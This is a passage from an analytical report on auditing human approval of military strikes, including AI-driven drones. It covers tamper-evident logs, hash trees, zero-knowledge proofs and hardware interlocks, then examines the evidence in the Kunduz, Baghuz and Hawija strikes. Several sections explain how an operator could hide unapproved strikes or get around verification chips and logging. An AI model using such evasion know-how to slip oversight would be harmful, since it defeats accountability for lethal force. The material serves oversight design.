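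This works only if the inspector has a trustworthy list of releases. Zhao proves that the force's own log is not enough. On Monday night, a force might make 40 strikes, all approved, and log all of them. On Tuesday night, it might do the same but also make a 41st strike without approval and leave it out of the log. Apart from the date, the logs would look the same, and every signature, chain and lodged summary would be valid on both nights. Any check based only on these logs must give the same result for both, so if it confirms that a person approved every strike, it is wrong about Tuesday. According to *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging signed permissions given to AI agents, auditors could verify completeness without trusting the operator. Given Zhao's proof, they could establish only that no entry has disappeared since the operator sealed the log.

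The remedy is a second record that the audited party neither writes nor controls. In Zhao's main example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders, and the mail gateway keeps its own list of sent emails. For a drone, the nearest equivalent is a glass box with its own release sensor, or a count of munitions before and after each flight. A log kept by another branch of the same army would be a weaker substitute, because one general can command both branches.

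Zhao's method can return three verdicts on the claim that a person approves every strike: refuted, supported or undecidable. One release on the independent list is enough to refute the claim if the approval log is complete and contains no match. To support it, the inspector needs evidence covering every strike. If the approval log for the hour of a release has been lost, the question is undecidable, because the log may have contained a matching approval. Zhao would report the loss as a separate fault in record-keeping, which is more lenient than counting it as a failed check.

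The email example also shows two kinds of approval that are easy to confuse. In one case, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm. In another, a separate server had recorded the user's approval beforehand, for a named recipient and a particular attachment. Only the second met the firm's policy. A strike log in which the console's software notes "operator confirmed" is like the chat window's record, so an inspector should ask for an approval that a separate system issued before the weapon was released.

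Kamimura proposes a different completeness rule, under which every AI strike recommendation must receive exactly one human decision. The sample check does not cover weapon releases, so it would pass a strike that no software had recommended, or two bombs dropped after one approval. It would also report some lawful conduct as a violation. If a commander approved a strike and then aborted it because a child had appeared, the check would find a second decision, or one that matched no recommendation.

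People who approve strikes one by one may stop examining the machine's suggestions after confirming many in a row. Zhao suggests that a person could instead approve a defined batch of actions, and auditors could still check each action against that batch. This may be sensible for emails to one recipient, but approving attacks on a list of 20 people with one signature would defeat the human-confirmation rule, however well the log recorded it.

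### Opening two fields out of eight

Inspectors need parts of the records to check these rules, but the state wants to keep the rest secret. Suppose each approval record has eight fields, and the state is willing to reveal only the approver's role and the time. It can reveal just those two by using a hash tree, which combines the hashes of the fields in pairs until one top hash remains. The state gives the inspectors the top hash on the day of the strike.

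A toy rule shows how this works. It combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The state first combines each field with its own secret random number. It codes the role "commander" as 2 and combines it with 58, and it writes the time 14:31 as 1431 and combines it with 41. The table gives the results for all eight fields and for each later step.

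| Field | Code | Code of the pair | Code of the four | Top hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver's identity | 27 | 97 | 18 | 15 |
| Approver's role | 88 | | | |
| Time of approval | 40 | 61 | | |
| Location | 63 | | | |
| Target description | 05 | 19 | 23 | |
| Munition | 72 | | | |
| Hash of the video | 36 | 38 | | |
| Order giving authority | 90 | | | |

Months later, the state tells an inspector that the approver was a commander. It gives her the random number 58 and three further codes: 27, 61 and 23. She calculates:

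3×58 + 7×2 = 188, so the role's code is 88

3×27 + 7×88 = 697, so the pair's code is 97

3×97 + 7×61 = 718, so the code of the four is 18

3×18 + 7×23 = 215, so the top hash is 15

The result matches the hash that the state lodged on the day. If the approver had been a commander but the state claimed it was a legal adviser, number 3, the result would be 56 instead. With two-digit codes, a cheat could find a false record that gives the same hash, but with a real hash function that is practically impossible.

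Three further codes are enough because eight fields form three levels of pairs, and the inspector needs one neighbouring code at each level. Doubling the number of fields adds one more code, so an hour of video cut into 3,600 one-second pieces would need 12. To check the time, she needs 63, 97 and 23. If the state opens the role and the time together, she needs only 27, 63 and 23 to check both, since she can work out 97 and 61 herself.

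The random numbers protect the fields that stay closed. To check the role, the inspector had to receive 27, the code for the approver's identity. If the state had hashed the identity alone, she could find the name by hashing a list of 5,000 officers and looking for a match. Each field needs its own random number because opening the role reveals the number used with it, and if the identity shared that number, she could search for the name in the same way. Kamimura's sample code hashes the commander's identity without a random number, so a leaked staff list would be enough to identify the officer.

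Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt each whole record with its own key. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without exposing the others. But the software derives all the keys in a batch from a single batch key, so if a court compels the operator to surrender that key, every record in the batch can be decrypted. A state that fears compelled disclosure might therefore be reluctant to use the method.

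### The warhead data exchange

The most developed design of this kind is for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, by Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov, describes how the United States and Russia could track each other's warheads without learning where they all are. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records that gains a record whenever the warhead moves, changes status or goes in for maintenance. Each record has 11 fields, including the time, place, people responsible and hash of the previous record.

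The owner hashes each field with its own random value, builds a hash tree and sends the top hash to the other state. It also sends a short mathematical proof that the hidden record obeys the treaty's rules, for example that dismantlement took place at a permitted site. The receiving state checks the proof and stores the hash. It cannot tell which warhead the hash concerns or how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it picks some of the stored hashes and names the fields it wants the owner to open. If it asks for the previous hash, it learns which two records belong to the same warhead.

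The two governments distrust each other's cryptography, so the system runs an American and a Russian hash function side by side, and a forger would have to defeat both. The design also allows for accidents. In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian warhead train by 24 hours, past the treaty's limit on travel time. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it marks the record as an exception and reveals the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or ask for consultations.

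Perry and Zhukov built a prototype and tested it on 59 American and 92 Russian cases with invented data. Sealing a record took an average of 157 milliseconds. Producing the codes needed to open selected fields took 591 milliseconds, and checking them took 77. At 10,000 records a day for 30 years, the receiving state would have to store about 22 gigabytes. The system was fast enough in these tests, but they could not show whether a state would keep honest records of its real warheads.

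The design relies on each country's own inventory database. Perry and Zhukov argue that these databases are accurate because a false entry could cause a state to lose track of a nuclear weapon, and because foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancy. Armed forces have weaker reasons to keep strike records accurate. A false approval entry does not misdirect a bomb, and it may protect the officer who made it. Warheads also exist for years, so inspectors can look for them, but a strike is over in seconds.

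The separately sealed fields, the challenges and the procedure for exceptions would all work for strikes. Without that procedure, honest crews might have to falsify records whenever jamming cut the link. The passport might also work if it followed each munition instead of each strike. The chain would begin when the munition left the factory and end with its approved release, recorded loss or destruction. Inspectors could compare the records with the missiles in the depot, and any missile missing without an approval would need an explanation. Tracking each munition is plausible for expensive guided missiles, but hardly for rifle ammunition or the grenades that soldiers attach to small drones.

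Opening a few fields can reveal more than the owner intends. Perry and Zhukov show that if a warhead's record mentions maintenance but no transport, the warhead must have been in the same place at the previous entry. If a state opens the times and locations of several strikes by one drone, inspectors can estimate the drone's speed and perhaps the area where it is based. The state would have to judge each request in light of what it had already opened.

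### Proving a rule without showing the record

The mathematical proof sent with each warhead record is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that hidden data satisfy a rule without seeing the data. An inspector could use one to check that the commander signed before the release, that the target lay inside the permitted area and that the munition was on an approved list, without opening any of the three fields to see its contents.

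The inspector ordinarily needs the commander's public key to check her signature, and that key may identify her. The state could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the record bears a valid signature from one of 300 registered commanders, without revealing which one.

These proofs still take a lot of computing time to generate. On the machine that Perry and Zhukov rented, preparing the data for one record took about 4 minutes 25 seconds, and generating the proof took almost 33 minutes. The proof was only 384 bytes long and took about 23 milliseconds to check. If a strike record needed a proof of similar size, a force that made 200 strikes a day would need six such machines. A force could afford that, and the proofs can be generated after the attack, but the process is far too slow for a weapon that needs proof of authorization before it fires.

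The choice of hash function accounts for much of the computation in these proofs. Perry and Zhukov report that checking one field's place in a SHA-256 tree takes about 826,000 elementary conditions, compared with about 4,050 for a newer function designed for such proofs. Switching to the newer function would make the proofs much faster, but the two governments would have to trust a function that neither has standardised.

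The tests used short coded fields, which suit rules about times, places and names. Nobody has written a rule that software can apply reliably to decide whether the man on the farm track was carrying a rifle or a hoe. If the force entered a false time, it could still produce a valid proof that the false time obeyed the treaty.

### Hardware that reports or refuses

Secure hardware could make false inputs harder to create. A sealed chip in the drone's camera could sign each image as it was taken, and another could report which version of the targeting software was running. More ambitiously, a chip in the firing circuit could block any munition release that lacked a valid signed approval.

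Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss the security of such devices in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mainly for AI chips in data centres. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because manufacturers rush to market and plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. A government might also have hidden a flaw in the design, and Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Flaws in physical casings may be even harder to find, because engineers cannot check casings with the formal methods that work for software.

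Their remedies include an open design that rival states develop together, or two processors from rival blocs that shut the device down when their outputs differ. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. With 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A data centre needs thousands of chips to train a large AI model, but 100 rigged drones could be enough for a massacre, so weapons would need much heavier sampling.

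*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews verification devices built into AI chips or attached to them. It finds that states could probably circumvent both kinds until research makes substantial progress, and that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attacks. The paper concerns data centres, where guards and cameras can watch the equipment. A drone stays with its owner for months and may end up with the enemy, along with any keys stored inside it.

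A chip that can stop a weapon from firing also creates a risk of sabotage. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a hidden flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Few armies would accept that risk in a weapon, or the risk that jamming could block a lawful approval. Hardware that only reports would therefore probably be easier to agree on, but it would reveal an unapproved attack only after it happened.

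### Proposals for military approval logs

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every military AI system to a responsible organisation and translating its mission plan and rules of engagement into conditions that software can test. A component called a legal interlock would check each action before the system carried it out, then allow it, deny it or refer it to an officer. It would also record the result, the version of the rules and the approving officer.

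For selected kinds of attack, the system could require several officers to approve before it fires. Each officer's interlock would be administered separately and would supply part of a digital credential, and the weapon would fire only if it received enough parts. Someone who stole one officer's key could not authorise a strike alone, but this protection would be lost if the officers left their keys with the same assistant.

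Outside those chosen categories, a system might attack without anyone confirming the particular target, as long as the attack fitted rules a commander had approved before launch. The log would then contain a genuine human approval of the plan, but a human-confirmation rule requires approval of each strike. An inspector would have to check both that the officer signed and what the signature covered.

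Blycha and colleagues describe defence use only in outline and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They have not yet written a full threat model, an account of the attacks the system must withstand, but they say it must cover the interlock forging or suppressing the records it creates. Until they solve that problem, the interlock cannot serve as the independent second record in Zhao's sense, even though every action is supposed to pass through it.

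*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) focuses on the risk from a different party, the company that supplies the AI model. If the supplier holds the logs, the armed force may be unable to reconstruct why the software suppressed or changed an output. Wei and Shu want the state to own the logging and authorisation layers and to record the model version, the instructions it received and every human intervention. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment. State ownership would help a military investigator, but foreign inspectors would still depend on the state's honesty.

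For civilian AI, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* to log who approved each release of a system, the test results behind the approval, and any exemptions from the usual rules. Adding such entries to strike logs could be useful. If a drone mistook a hoe for a rifle, they could show that an officer had accepted a known fault in the software weeks before the strike.

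Kamimura defines four levels of outside access to a military log, from proof that a log exists to full disclosure. At the level called "completeness proof", the sample program outputs a top hash, the number of AI recommendations, the number of human decisions and statistics on how long the reviews took. The recipient cannot check these figures against the hash without the underlying records or a zero-knowledge proof, which the program does not supply. An adversary could also learn from the figures how many targets the software had proposed, although the draft labels them unclassified.

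None of these proposals makes an officer think before signing. Blycha and colleagues concede that their system would not prevent an officer from approving a strike without evaluating it, though it would record the approval and attribute it to that officer.

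## Kunduz, 2009: recorded approvals examined in court

Early on 4 September 2009, Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered two US jets to bomb a pair of fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had hijacked near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. The bombs also killed villagers who had come for the fuel. Although the jets had crews, Klein's position was much like that of a commander of armed drones, because he was several kilometres away and saw the people only on a screen. Investigators later had the video, the radio traffic and a written log. A prosecutor, a parliamentary inquiry and several courts examined the case over more than eleven years. The dispute was about what Klein believed at the time and whether he had good reason to believe it, since nobody seriously disputed that he had approved the strike.

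### From the hijacking to the bombs

The most detailed official account of the night is *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), the redacted decision in which Germany's federal prosecutor general (Generalbundesanwalt) closed the criminal case. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River at about 18:15 on 3 September, 7 kilometres from Klein's base. The Taliban called in more fighters and asked villagers for help, some of whom brought canisters. At about 20:00 an informant told a German special forces unit about the hijacking.

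An aircraft found the tankers at about 00:15, and Klein went to the special forces' command post to watch its video. There, an air controller spoke to the aircrews by radio, a captain passed on the informant's reports, and a sergeant kept the log. The controller estimated that up to 70 people were at the tankers. The aircrew reported small arms and anti-tank weapons but could not tell whether everyone was armed. Klein could not make out any weapons on the screen.

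The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 00:48. The headquarters of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, would send a replacement only if Klein declared "troops in contact", meaning that his soldiers had met the enemy. He made the declaration knowing it was not literally true. He regarded the tankers and the armed men as an imminent threat to his base, and assumed that headquarters understood the situation. A signed log would have preserved his declaration exactly, but someone who read only the log would have thought his soldiers were in a firefight.

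Two US F-15s arrived at about 01:08. Their crews suggested 2,000-pound bombs, but Klein chose 500-pound ones with delayed fuses to limit the damage. The crews also recommended a "show of force", a low pass over the sandbank to scatter the people. Klein refused because the people had stayed through hours of aircraft noise and low passes had previously failed to drive off insurgents. He also rejected the crews' suggestions to attack anyone who fled.

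Meanwhile, the captain had the informant called at least seven times on Klein's orders. Each time, the informant said that only insurgents were on the sandbank. Klein gave the order at about 01:40, the controller passed it to the pilots, and the bombs fell at 01:49.

### Gaps in the evidence

Accounts differ on when the order was given. The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010), which relays a newspaper report on Klein's closed testimony, puts it at 01:50, a minute after the bombs fell. The discrepancy had no legal consequences because Klein accepted responsibility, but a time-stamped approval would have resolved it.

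The gap in the evidence about the informant was more serious. His answers went by telephone to an interpreter, then to the captain, then to Klein. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) reproduces the prosecutor's list of evidence, which includes the F-15 radio traffic but no recording of these calls or of the conversation in the command post. The captain's written reports on what the informant said support Klein's account. But the captain was also the only witness to the handover of that information, so his reports and his testimony are not independent of each other.

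The list also does not mention radio traffic with the first aircraft, whose crew had reported the weapons. That traffic may be in the 164 folders the defence ministry supplied. The video that the Generalbundesanwalt analysed came from the F-15s and covered roughly the last half hour before the strike.

That video showed two stationary trucks, two smaller vehicles beside them, and people walking back and forth between the tankers and the riverbanks. The prosecutor found that this matched the informant's story of insurgents emptying the tanks. But villagers collecting fuel would have looked much the same. Taliban fighters and civilians wore similar clothes, and the German government later described the people in the infrared images as dots of heat. The video could therefore confirm what the people were doing, but not the informant's claim about who they were.

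### The prosecutor's decision

The prosecutor opened a formal criminal investigation of Klein and the air controller on 12 March 2010, questioned both men and two witnesses later that month, and closed the case on 16 April. *Ermittlungsverfahren wegen des Luftangriffs vom 4. September 2009 eingestellt* (2010), a press release from his office, the Bundesanwaltschaft, calls the investigation the first comprehensive criminal review of a deadly air strike ordered by German soldiers.

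Under Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, Klein would have been guilty only if he had expected, with certainty, civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. He said he had expected none. The Federal Prosecutor General believed him, for reasons that went well beyond the recordings. The strike took place in the middle of the night during Ramadan, in a Taliban stronghold, at least 850 metres from the nearest village. Intelligence had warned of an attack on the base with vehicle bombs. The informant had been right a few days earlier. About four hours before the strike, Klein had refused to bomb a disabled German truck because a building stood 65 metres away.

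The prosecutor then considered murder under the ordinary criminal code. The killings met the definition of murder unless the law of armed conflict justified them, so he had to ask whether Klein's view of the situation was reasonable as well as sincere. He concluded that Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were present and no time for further checks. He added that the strike would have been proportionate even if Klein should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths. On that view, even a much fuller record proving that the danger to civilians was foreseeable might not have led to charges.

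The prosecutor saw no need to question the pilots. He reasoned that they might have had sharper pictures, but the case depended on what Klein knew when he gave the order. This is the correct way to judge Klein's state of mind. But the prosecutor could freeze the same video and count, which gave him an advantage over everyone in the command post.

### How many people died

His count of the still images gave 30 to 50 people on the sandbank just before the bombs hit. Other counts differed widely:

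| Who counted | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The informant, ten minutes after the strike | About 70 dead, no civilians | Unknown |
| A German patrol, almost 11 hours after the strike | 12 or 13 dead | Traces at the site |
| An Afghan government commission | 99 dead, including 30 civilians | Interviews, a site visit and intelligence data |
| A list held by the UN mission | 109 dead, 33 injured | Probably interviews in the villages |
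| The UN mission's annual report | 74 civilians dead | Its own investigation |
| Karim Popal, a lawyer for the victims | 113 dead | Documents from families |

The Generalbundesanwalt concluded that about 50 people were killed or injured, clearly more of them Taliban than civilians. He distrusted the village lists because families had reasons to deny Taliban links and might hope for compensation. He called the video the only objective evidence, but acknowledged that the camera could have missed people inside or under the vehicles, or outside the frame. About 50 names appeared on all the lists, which fits his estimate but does not rule out a higher number. Germany eventually paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people, without accepting a legal obligation.

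A longer record of the aftermath might have narrowed the range of death toll estimates. A drone did not inspect the site until about 08:00, and by the time the patrol arrived, local people had taken the bodies away. The prosecutor ruled out exhumations and DNA tests because of local religious and social customs. He also considered the number of dead irrelevant to Klein's guilt, since Klein could have honestly mistaken even a large crowd for fighters.

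### Parliament and the civil courts

Klein testified before the parliamentary inquiry, although the criminal case entitled him to refuse. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2010), the transcript of a secret session, he says it is right to review a decision that cost lives, but that commanders must always decide without a complete picture. He also describes a firefight in April 2009 in which he used a low pass and flares but withheld bombs because nobody had clearly identified the enemy. The prosecutor cited his restraint that day as evidence that he was a careful commander. Because Klein had used the milder option before, his refusal to use it in September is harder to assess without knowing how well it had worked.

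The inquiry reported in October 2011. According to the European Court of Human Rights judgment, it found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and broken some of ISAF's rules of engagement. It also found that, on the information available to it, the strike was not proportionate and he should not have ordered it. But it called his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. These findings contradict the prosecutor less than they seem to. The prosecutor had set the rules of engagement aside because they protected civilians more strictly than the law required, and he judged proportionality by what Klein expected rather than by what investigators learned later.

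The political parties drew different conclusions from the same hearings. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group concluded that the special forces captain had suggested looking for the tankers to test his informant's reliability. If so, Klein based his decision on a source the captain was still testing, although the captain had told Klein that the informant had proved reliable before. *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*, the account by the Left Party's parliamentary group, goes further and calls the strike a breach of international law and the criminal investigation a formality.

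The public had little way to choose between these versions. According to the Washington Examiner's *German General*, a German general said that NATO's investigation had exonerated the armed forces. The same article reports that the investigation report was classified and that the defence ministry was preparing a translation for the leaders of the parliamentary groups. Franz Josef Jung, the defence minister at the time of the strike, had insisted that only Taliban had died. *Zwei Bomben zuviel*, an article by the German civil rights group Humanistische Union, points out that he already had ISAF and military police findings that mentioned civilian casualties. He later had to resign as a minister.

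Abdul Hanan, an Afghan who lost two sons aged 12 and 8 in the strike, sued Germany for compensation, along with another claimant. They lost in Bonn, in Cologne and finally, in 2016, before the Federal Court of Justice. That court held that individuals could not claim damages directly under international law, and that German state liability law did not cover foreign citizens harmed by German forces in a war abroad. It also found no culpable breach by Klein, because he had taken all feasible precautions and could not have foreseen that civilians were present. The civil courts thus judged that Klein had acted reasonably, although the inquiry's view was that he should not have ordered the strike.

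### Hanan v. Germany

Hanan also tried to reopen the criminal case. He filed a complaint on 12 April 2010, four days before the prosecutor closed the investigation without hearing him. His lawyer could not see the unclassified parts of the file until September, and received the redacted decision in October. In February 2011 the Düsseldorf Court of Appeal rejected his request for charges as inadmissible, partly because he had not properly discussed the radio minutes and the F-15 video, and had not made clear which evidence he had been able to see. The court said it had taken his limited access into account, but he still had to challenge the official reading of records that the state controlled and had partly classified.

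The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the outcome in 2015. It found that the prosecutor had not been arbitrary in concluding that nobody could prove Klein knew for certain that civilians would be hurt. The court thought more eyewitnesses would not have helped, because nobody doubted the bombing or the deaths.

Hanan then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in February 2021. He argued that Germany had failed to investigate the strike effectively, as the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. He did not ask the court to decide whether the strike itself was lawful. All 17 judges found no violation, although three thought the court should not have heard the case, because the deaths had occurred outside Germany's jurisdiction.

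The judges agreed with Hanan that Klein should not have taken part in early interviews and visits for an investigation into his own conduct. But they saw no realistic risk that he had spoiled the decisive evidence, because radio recordings and infrared images that "could not be tampered with", and that investigators had secured immediately, supported his account of what he believed.

The judges seem to have trusted the recordings because of who held them and how quickly investigators secured them. The judgment does not mention hashes or signatures. The cameras belonged to the US Air Force, which Klein did not command, so the recordings were closer to Zhao's independent second record than a log kept at his own base would have been. They were strong evidence of what the pilots and the controller said and of what the cameras filmed, but only indirect evidence of what Klein believed. They do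 not include the informant's assurances, on which his belief largely depended.

### The case against the investigation

Hanan's lawyers argued that the investigation was too narrow. An honest belief might protect Klein from a charge of intentional killing, but a prosecutor should also have examined whether he had been negligent in forming it, and whether the strike was lawful on the actual facts. Villagers and pilots can add little about Klein's state of mind, but they are important witnesses to what a careful commander could have found out.

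The informant's location was disputed. The Generalbundesanwalt reported Klein's firm impression that the informant could see the sandbank, because his descriptions matched the video. Hanan alleged that the informant had not been there, but the Düsseldorf court said Hanan had offered no suitable evidence for this. The prosecutor also took Ramadan as a reason to expect civilians to stay at home at night, while Hanan thought it was why many would have been outside. Villagers could have been asked about both points. The UN mission, which did investigate locally, concluded that the presence of many civilians "should have been apparent".

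The lawyers also complained about the investigators. The first team at the site came from Klein's own base, and nobody separated the soldiers involved before questioning them. The prosecutor took no investigative steps in Afghanistan and asked no independent military experts to assess the images, and his formal investigation lasted only five weeks. The parliamentary inquiry, by contrast, questioned the pilots, the interpreter and the surviving tanker driver.

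The European Court of Human Rights answered many of these points. German prosecutors had no legal power to investigate in Afghanistan without international legal assistance, and the patrol at the site had come under fire. Officers from several countries had contributed to the ISAF report on which the prosecutor relied. The judges accepted that more witnesses would have revealed nothing further about Klein's expectations, and found that Germany had established the facts of the decision thoroughly and reliably. This is persuasive on Klein's sincerity but less so on whether his belief was reasonable, since it depended on one informant whose answers nobody had recorded and whom the prosecutor did not list among his witnesses.

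Recordings of the seven calls would have shown what the interpreter asked, how the informant knew the answers and whether the informant hesitated. A short statement by Klein before the strike, explaining why he believed everyone on the sandbank was a fighter, would have recorded his reasons before he knew the result. Both would have given the courts better evidence, but the courts would still have had to decide whether a careful commander would have relied on one unseen informant or tried the low pass first.

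Wolfgang Kaleck, one of Hanan's lawyers, called the criminal proceedings a secret trial in an interview with Steinmaier (2010), *Das ist ein Geheimprozess*. *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021), a Verfassungsblog commentary on the Strasbourg ruling, calls the finding of no violation unconvincing. *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), a statement by Kaleck's human rights organisation, the ECCHR, calls the result disappointing but welcomes the court's confirmation that Germany had to investigate the strike to the Convention's standards even though it took place in Afghanistan.

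## Baghuz, 2019, and Hawija, 2015: disputed log entries and missing video

The judges in the Kunduz case could rely on radio traffic and video that investigators had secured immediately. After a US strike at Baghuz in eastern Syria on 18 March 2019, a military lawyer tried to secure the evidence the same day, but an official investigator later could not find one of the videos, and the lawyer did not trust the strike log. After a strike on Hawija in northern Iraq by Dutch forces in June 2015, the Dutch defence ministry told an inquiry that a video no longer existed, although two of the ministry's air bases held copies.

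### The strike at Baghuz

Most of what the public knows about Baghuz comes from The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), which was based on confidential documents and interviews with people involved. In March 2019, the last Islamic State fighters were trapped in a riverside camp with many women and children. Task Force 9, a classified US special operations unit, coordinated the ground fighting and called in air strikes. It worked so secretly that the US air operations centre in Qatar did not know the strike was coming.

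US Central Command, which oversaw the war, told the Times that hundreds of fighters had attacked before dawn. By mid-morning the coalition's drones had fired all their missiles. At about 10:00 allied Syrian forces reported that they might be overrun and asked for an air strike. A special forces officer watched a group of fighters through the task force's own drone, which had only a standard-definition camera. He saw no civilians and ordered the strike. An F-15E jet dropped a 500-pound bomb and, five minutes later, two 2,000-pound bombs.

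The attack appears in the strike log as self-defence. Analysts and lawyers normally reviewed a strike beforehand, but a unit could skip much of that review by claiming imminent danger to itself or its allies. By late 2018 the task force claimed self-defence for about 80 per cent of the strikes it called in. These strikes probably also leave a thinner record, because fewer people have to write down why they agreed.

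Meanwhile, staff in Qatar were watching the same ground through a high-definition drone. The Times reports that the drone's footage showed a crowd of women and children, and two or three men with rifles who did not appear to be fighting. After the first bomb, one analyst asked in the chat who had dropped it. Another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Central Command said that the task force did not know the high-definition drone was there. It also said that 80 people were killed, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that the status of the other 60 was unclear.

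Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, ordered the F-15E squadron and the drone crew to preserve their video and other evidence. He reported a possible war crime to his superiors. He also warned that the task force seemed to be adding details to the strike log that would justify a claim of self-defence. His superiors opened no investigation, and in August 2019 he complained to the Defense Department's inspector general.

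Gene Tate, an evaluator in that office, obtained video from several drones but could not find the task force's own drone footage. He also received two versions of the task force's casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that the law of armed conflict might have been violated. The copy from Central Command did not include that opinion. Tate says the office forced him out in 2020 after he criticised its leaders. A spokesperson for the office disputed his account and said it had alerted Central Command soon after the complaint.

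### The Garrett review

Two weeks after the Times published its report, the US defence secretary asked General Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett was not a complete outsider, since he had led Army Central Command until ten days before the strike, according to Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). His committee of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video.

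Only Garrett's short summary is public, as U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). Garrett found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. The ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area and, "through no fault of his own", had relied on data that was not fully accurate. Like the German prosecutor in the Kunduz case, Garrett judged the commander by what he knew at the time.

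He also found no evidence for the Times's allegations of a cover-up. He agreed with an earlier finding that Korsak's complaint was unsubstantiated, and wrote that some of its assertions lacked evidence or rested on inaccurate or false information. But he confirmed that both the first assessment of the casualty allegation and the formal investigation missed their deadlines. Nobody took the administrative steps to close the case, which kept it out of the reports to Congress, and it was still open in May 2022.

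Garrett's rejection carries weight because he saw classified material that the reporters knew only in part. But his summary does not mention the strike log, the high-definition footage, the task force's missing video or the two versions of the casualty report, so outsiders cannot tell whether he disproved each of these allegations or found an innocent explanation for them. CIVIC (2022), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, asked the Pentagon to publish the full review. Human Rights Watch criticised a lack of information from witnesses and an "overly elastic definition of combatants". According to Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*, unnamed US officials had told the Times that the assessment counted every adult man at the site as a fighter, armed or not.

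### Checking the strike log

If the task force had chained its log and regularly sent summary hashes to an outside body, Garrett could have confirmed or refuted Korsak's suspicion about added details. The outside body could have checked the result without reading the rest of the log. A late addition would not prove fraud, since a soldier in a hard fight may have good reason to fill in the details afterwards. The log should accept such additions as new entries with their own timestamps.

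The chain would have preserved any justification the officer entered before the first bomb fell, whether it was true, a lie or an honest mistake. Nobody could have told a lie from a mistake using the log alone.

Testing the justification requires evidence from outside the task force, and the high-definition footage came close to the independent second record that Zhao recommends. It was not fully independent, because Central Command oversaw both sides and, according to the Times, was slow to give Tate evidence. The footage also shows what the officer could have seen with a better camera, which may differ from what he did see. Investigators need the task force's own video to establish what he saw. A hash of that video, deposited on the day of the strike, could have confirmed that a copy was genuine if one were found, but it could not have replaced the missing footage.

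The missing legal opinion is an easier case. If the lawyer had signed it as a separate entry in a chained file, anyone who received the shorter version could have seen that an entry was missing. They would still have had to ask whether somebody had suppressed the opinion or a later assessment had replaced it.

A chain can prove that a report was late but does not alert anyone. An outside register of casualty allegations, with a due date for each, would have shown Baghuz as overdue within weeks or months. When the Times published its report, the official count of civilians killed in Iraq and Syria in 2019 was 22, which did not include any deaths from the Baghuz strikes.

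### The Hawija strike and the commander's form

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija. Explosives stored there blew up with far more force than the planners had calculated, and at least 70 civilians died. The public learned only in 2019 that the Netherlands had carried out the attack. The government set up an inquiry in 2020, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), known as the Sorgdrager commission after its chair.

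The commission reported in January 2025 that the intelligence services had missed the large store of explosives. Both the Dutch and the US military should have known that people lived in the industrial zone around the target. The Netherlands had posted neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser to the operations centre in Qatar to check Dutch strikes. For years the government had failed to tell parliament that civilians had died.

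The commission also criticised the After Action Report, a form that Dutch prosecutors use to decide whether to look further into a strike. Within hours of the attack, the commander of the Dutch detachment phoned the ministry to say that civilians might have died. The form he submitted did not mention possible civilian deaths, and the prosecutors saw no reason to investigate when they received it on 29 June. They began to gather facts only after February 2016, when the ministry sent them two US reports. The ministry had waited months for the more detailed one, despite repeated requests.

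The Sorgdrager commission concluded that the commander should have reported his suspicion on the form. Three outside investigators later cleared him, as the defence minister told parliament in *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). They read more than 500 such forms and found a suspicion of civilian casualties on only one. By custom, commanders reported only what they or a coalition partner had observed. That custom is a good defence of the commander, but it also suggests that the forms were a poor way to alert prosecutors. A signature and a hash would have shown that his form was genuine and unaltered, but it would have taken a sealed recording of his phone call to show how what the ministry heard differed from what the prosecutors read.

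### How the Hawija video went missing

The morning after the attack, a Dutch F-16 returning from another mission filmed the damage. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to this film. For this second outside inquiry, the commission searched the ministry's data systems and spoke to about 30 people. The table follows the report's reconstruction, with times in UTC.

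| Date | Event |
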